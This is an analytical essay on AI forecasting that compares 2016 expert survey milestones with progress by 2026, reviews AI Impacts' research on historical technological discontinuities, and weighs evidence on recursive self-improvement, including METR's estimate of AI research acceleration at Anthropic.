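**Robots and games.** Respondents expected robots to fold laundry by early 2022. The same ScienceBlog summary puts robots' success rate at about 12% on real household tasks such as folding laundry or washing dishes, but progress has recently been fast. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* describes a set of household challenges by the roboticist Benjie Holson, who thought home robots were 15 years away. Robots were folding laundry within months. The milestone also requires them to fold as well and as fast as a shop employee, which a successful demonstration does not establish. The LEGO milestone is harder to judge because the word "any" includes sets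 with thousands of small parts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that robots still struggle in unstructured environments.

Respondents in both 2016 and 2022 expected AI to master Angry Birds first. In the interview, Grace described an annual contest in which programs were getting close to human level, but a small contest is a poor guide to what a leading lab could do in a year if it tried. General models have not caught up with humans at games either. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), an August check of one researcher's forecasts for the year, found that AI still played games well below the level of top human players.

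Stanford HAI says robots are generally weak but autonomous vehicles are an exception, with mass-scale deployment and promising early safety records. That makes the 2027 forecast for truck driving plausible, but carrying passengers in cars does not show that a machine can handle a loaded truck or do the parts of the job outside the cab, which the forecast also covers.

The Putnam exam of December 2025 had 12 problems. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the company's system received them from an official proctor as each part began and solved all 12, eight of them within the exam time. The best of more than 4,300 students scored 110 points out of 120, according to MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026). Eight perfect solutions would be worth 80 points, so if only solutions finished within the six-hour limit count, the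 system scored below the best student.

The time limit is now the only reason for doubt. *LEAP* (2026), a paper on a theorem-proving system unrelated to the forecasting panel of the same name, lists three systems that solved all 12 problems. Their total running times were 822, 2,682 and 3,889 minutes, and the exam allows 360, although a computer can work on several problems at once. In *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP*, Baudart and Lelarge (2026) report that Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model with access to a proof checker, solved 10 of the 12. In 2016, the respondents who answered in years had put even a 10% chance of reaching the milestone 15 years away.

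**Mathematical research.** The full milestone requires a system to "routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems that are publishable in top mathematics journals" and to come up with the theorems itself. The most famous recent result does not meet it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of the company's AI, as Associated Press reported in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). The next day the communities behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, published that month, quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until Claude outpaced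 him near the end. The system therefore did not work autonomously, and it did not choose the theorem.

Other results come closer. OpenAI published 722 papers with AI-created solutions on one day in October 2026, as Palazzolo reported in *How OpenAI Beat Math*. That number makes "routinely" hard to deny, even if many of the papers would not reach a top journal. A month earlier, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), the company claimed its agents had solved a major problem in 88 hours, but outside mathematicians had yet to review the paper. Awan (2026) notes in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* that the agents built on human research. Human mathematicians build on earlier research too, so this alone does not make the work less autonomous.

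The remaining step is coming up with theorems worth proving, since people had posed the famous problems. Under the survey's standard of feasibility, it would be hard to argue that no leading lab could do this within a year. The change was recent and quick. In June 2026 the best model solved only six or seven of ten unseen research problems, as Howlett reported in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (2026), and top mathematicians still did better.

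### Where the errors lie

The errors depended on the type of task. Respondents expected robots and game-playing programs too soon, but expected progress in language and code a few years too late and in mathematics decades too late. In 2023, Levermore had already noted faster progress than forecast in text and coding and slower progress in games and robotics.

Proof checkers may explain part of the surprise in mathematics. *LEAP* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model from Google, solved none of the 12 Putnam problems in 128 attempts when it had to write each formal proof in one go. The systems that solved all 12 could revise their attempts after feedback. A robot folding a shirt has no comparably easy and exact way to learn what it did wrong.

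Some recent forecasts about software have also been too cautious. In a survey that opened in April 2026, forecasters predicted the longest task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. By 8 May a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a researcher at METR, the organization that runs the test, describes making software forecasts in January and finding them much too conservative a month later. But one-year forecasts for tests of AI research skills were mostly accurate, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025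 AI progress?*.

### What the milestones imply for HLMI

Levermore thought his result was a reason to trust the experts' longer forecasts slightly more, but he found no evidence on whether people who forecast well over a few years also forecast well over decades. The HLMI forecast itself can't be tested yet, because the survey gave HLMI only a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, so its absence would be likely even if the forecast were accurate.

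The milestones that respondents placed furthest away are a better guide. Only three had a median of more than 30 years: the Putnam competition, mathematical research, and writing a *New York Times* best-seller. In about ten years, AI has done one of the two mathematical milestones and nearly done the other. They are closer to one surprise than two because they are in the same field, but that is still a poor record for forecasts about as long as the one for HLMI.

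The error about mathematical research is especially informative, because respondents put it 43 years away and HLMI 45. They apparently thought that machines would be able to do almost everything else by the time they could do research mathematics. One possible conclusion is that HLMI will also arrive decades early. But HLMI requires machines to do every task, so it cannot arrive before the slowest one:

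T(HLMI) ≥ max(T<sub>1</sub>, T<sub>2</sub>, …, T<sub>n</sub>)

where T<sub>i</sub> is the date at which machines can do task i better and more cheaply than people. Early success in mathematics does not change that maximum while robots still struggle with laundry. The milestones are therefore good evidence that machines will do most intellectual work sooner than the 2016 respondents expected, and weaker evidence about HLMI.

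The 2016 respondents expected machines to replace surgeons well before AI researchers, but so far the opposite order looks more likely. If machines take over AI research first, they could also speed up work on robots. The remaining physical tasks might then be automated sooner than the slow progress of robots up to 2026 would suggest.

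## Past technologies and measured trends

Grace prefers measured trends partly because simple extrapolation beats experts, a finding that comes largely from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political forecasts. In the transcript by Wiblin and Harris, Wiblin suggests that this well-known result discouraged people from forecasting AI at all. Grace agrees, but thinks they were too pessimistic. She says people predict many things well, such as the climate of Oxford in five years or the price of computing, which had fallen fairly steadily for decades. But people don't count easy predictions as successes, she adds, and organizers of forecasting contests choose hard questions.

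Tetlock studied politics, so his finding is stronger evidence against relying on experts than it is for extrapolating trends in AI. A trend line also shows only how fast a measured quantity is growing, so forecasters still have to work out how much of that quantity a machine needs to do surgery.

AI Impacts tried to make that link for hardware by asking when a computer as powerful as a human brain would cost no more per hour than a well-paid person. Existing estimates of the brain's computing power differed by about ten orders of magnitude, partly because nobody knows what counts as a calculation in a brain. The team instead used a benchmark of how fast a computer can send messages along the links of a large network. By this measure, the brain was roughly equal to the largest supercomputers of the time. Running that much hardware cost about $5,000 to $200,000 an hour, compared with about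 $100 for the person, but the uncertainty was so large that the team gave a 30% chance that hardware had already passed the human level. Grace also discussed OpenAI's finding that the computing power used to train the most prominent AI systems had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, or grown nearly elevenfold a year. She inferred that developers were spending much more, since chips were not getting cheaper at anything like that rate, but no budget can grow that fast for long.

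Extrapolation works only while a trend holds. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each predicted data that had been held back. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Grace's team studied more extreme departures, in which a technology suddenly jumps far ahead of its trend.

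### Measuring a jump

The team collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have leapt ahead. As AI Impacts (2019) explains, its researchers asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty and searched online for graphs that rose abruptly. For each technology they investigated, they chose something measurable, gathered historical records and estimated the rate of progress before each new record. They then calculated how many years early the record had come:

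D = (x<sub>new</sub> − x<sub>old</sub>) / r − Δt

Here x<sub>old</sub> and x<sub>new</sub> are the previous and new records, r is the earlier rate of progress per year, and Δt is the number of years between the records. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the team updated until 2020, gives the example of a technology that stands at 600 units and has been improving by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the old rate, but they took five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Subtracting the five years ensures that a return to the trend after a long pause doesn't count as a jump.

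*Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives a real example from bridges. The record span for a suspension bridge grew from 176 meters in 1826 to 564 meters in 1929, or 3.8 meters a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 meters, which would have taken over 130 years at the earlier rate.

The team called a jump of at least 10 years "substantial" and one of at least 100 years "large". Many of these jumps appeared in sparse or erratic data, where almost any new record would depart from the expected trend. The team therefore called a jump "robust" only if a researcher judged that it departed clearly from a well-formed trend.

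### What the team found

Grace knew of four cases when she spoke to Wiblin in 2018. Nuclear weapons were worth about 6,000 years of earlier progress in explosives, and new superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, were worth about 100. Jet-propelled cars and airplanes had each produced a jump of more than ten years. By 2020 her team had examined 38 trends and found 88 discontinuities of more than ten years, 39 of them large. Only ten events had caused a large and robust one:

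| Event | What improved | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
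| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
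| The superconductor YBa<sub>2</sub>Cu<sub>3</sub>O<sub>7</sub>, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

The main count excludes jet cars because their records were never ten years ahead of a single straight line through all land speed records. If the history is divided into several shorter trends, jet cars do count, with records 12 and 13 years ahead of trend.

Grace wrote in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. She had earlier treated the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that few existed, but the systematic search found many where nobody had been looking. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump, but such jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress the team measured.

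Neither of the AI trends the team examined contained a jump of more than ten years' worth of progress. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point in 2008 stands out for being four years ahead of the trend. AlexNet, a neural network that greatly improved automatic image labeling in 2012, was only a few years ahead. The chess result is solid, but the team had only two years of earlier contest results to compare with AlexNet, too few to show what normal progress looked like.

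### How far the method can be trusted

The team picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, and 32% of them had a large, robust one. AI Impacts therefore calls this figure a "loose upper bound" for similar technologies. The share could also be higher than 32%, because the team studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period.

The size of a jump also depends on the curve that researchers expect a technology to follow. In about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. If researchers assume that explosives improve by a steady percentage, power had been doubling every 500 years and then doubled about 11 times at once, a jump of some 5,600 years. (The team's fuller data give the figure of 7,000.) If they assume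 that explosives improve by a steady amount, the same numbers give a jump of 3 million years.

Whether ship size made a large jump depends on the curve fitted to the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. On an exponential trend based on the Royal Navy's largest warships, it was about 400 years early, and the warships themselves had 17 smaller jumps across two measures of size. But the warships' growth rate had been rising, and a hyperbola fits them better. On a hyperbolic trend, size is proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the current year and T is the year in which the formula gives an infinite size. On that curve, all 17 jumps disappear and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. It could hardly have been earlier, because T fell in the late 1860s. The hyperbola fit the past well but was a terrible forecast, since by many measures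 about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship.

How large a jump appears also depends on what researchers measure. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, because nobody had built anything much taller than the pyramids for over four millennia. It was only 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure still standing. Nuclear weapons were a huge advance in energy per kilogram but not clearly an advance in energy per dollar. Jumps were most common in trends for single features of products, such as the size of a ship, with 4.6 jumps per trend compared with 0.7 for all other trends. If that holds for AI, a sudden jump on one benchmark is more likely than one in AI's economic value.

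Smooth progress can also produce a jump when a technology crosses a threshold. Early airplanes gradually improved in speed and range, but their speed didn't matter for Atlantic travel until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then they were about four times faster than the best ships. Someone who had plotted these trends could have predicted the jump, which supports Grace's case for collecting such data.

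A less selective sample gives a similar result. For *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not been looking for jumps. He read about each one and judged that 12 (24%) had shown a big discontinuity. He guessed that a third of those, or 4 of the 50 (about 10% after rounding), would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. A commenter from AI Impacts checked this guess against the seven technologies on Sempere's "big" list that the team had also studied, and found that three had passed, slightly more than Sempere assumed. The check is reassuring, but the sample is small and Sempere's own judgements were quick and subjective.

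Sempere then raised his estimate for AI to 30%, based on forecasting experience rather than a calculation. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* examines several proposed reasons why jumps might be more likely in AI than in other technologies. One is that intelligence might depend on a single simple algorithm that somebody could discover all at once. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things and jumps have still been rare. Another is that humans are vastly more successful than other apes despite a short evolutionary separation. But evolution was not selecting for science or engineering, and human success may owe more to sharing knowledge through language than to individual intelligence. These replies show that the arguments for a jump are incomplete, but they don't show that AI will progress smoothly.

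### Fast progress without a jump

Another commenter on Sempere's post thought that distinguishing continuous from discontinuous progress was almost useless for judging the risks of AI. The commenter argued that researchers can make nearly anything look continuous with enough hindsight and enough variables, and that a smooth trend is little comfort to people who were unaware of it. As an example, the commenter asked whether progress in large ships had been continuous from the Aztecs' point of view.

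The way jumps are measured supports this complaint. They are counted in years of progress at the earlier rate, so a jump looks small when earlier progress was fast. One participant in the same discussion imagined a secret government project that spent $1 trillion on AI when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. At the pace OpenAI had reported in 2018, that ten-thousandfold increase would count as slightly under four years of progress. AI Impacts also reconsidered the expected trend at each new data point, so a technology that accelerated steadily might never show a jump, however fast it progressed.

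Many researchers now expect AI to develop this way. Paul Christiano, who has long argued for this view, thinks AI that moderately speeds up progress will come years before AI that speeds it up a great deal. The historical study is therefore good evidence against a single overnight breakthrough, but it provides little evidence about how fast AI will improve once AI systems do much of the research.

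### The speed of a feedback loop

The best-known argument for very fast progress is the intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

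Grace, like half of her survey's respondents, was doubtful about the argument for explosive AI progress. She told Wiblin that it often amounts to saying that there will be a feedback loop and so things will go crazy, but "there are lots of feedback loops in the world. Usually the world doesn't explode". The economy already makes tools that help people make better tools, and it grows by a few percent a year. She wanted to measure how research effort turns into results, to learn how fast an AI feedback loop would run. Her impression was that in many fields, rapidly growing effort had produced only steady progress. She still expected research to go faster once AI did it.

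Economists can state the missing quantity exactly. Wu (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, shows that acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. As a simple case, suppose that making AI 1% better raises research output by a%, and that 1% more research output makes AI b% better. One trip around the loop turns a 1% improvement into a further improvement of ab%. If r = ab is less than 1, each round adds less than the one before, and the total is

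1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r)

With r = 0.5, for instance, a 1% improvement eventually becomes 2% and the process stops. If r is more than 1, each round adds more than the last. Even then, the speed depends on whether a round takes a month or a decade. Wu roughly calculated from existing data that in September 2026 the loops were too weak to sustain themselves, though they seemed to be getting stronger.

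A direct measurement came two months later. METR, the evaluation organization, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks to study internal data and interview about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on well-specified tasks, the company's models were probably improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, although METR would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

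AI Impacts had written that it would find the intelligence explosion argument stronger if someone showed that the feedback loop was unusually fast and persistent, or if models based on measured relationships predicted very fast growth. METR's estimate is evidence that the loop already runs at a noticeable speed, but much weaker evidence that it will persist. A loop with r below 1 also speeds up progress for a while, so a single doubling is consistent with both a loop that will fade and one that will take off. By AI Impacts' measure, a year at twice the old pace puts a technology only one year ahead of its trend.

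The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace across different analyses of the benchmark scores, and it falls to 1.4 times when models from all developers are included. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Wu's model separates narrow abilities like these from broader, economically valuable ones because AI could get better at AI research benchmarks without improving as much elsewhere.

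Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds. A shipbuilder who extrapolated the Royal Navy's accelerating trend in ship size in 1858 would have expected ships of unlimited size within about a decade. Software does not face a ship's physical limits, so the comparison does not refute the extrapolation, but it does show that a good fit to an accelerating curve is weak evidence of where the curve will stop.

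Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Salvaggio is skeptical of that reason and points out that the company was about to sell shares to the public. Even the people who saw the redacted evidence found several plausible interpretations of it. Some of the data that Grace lacked in 2018 now existed, but Anthropic had commercial reasons to keep some of the most useful data secret.
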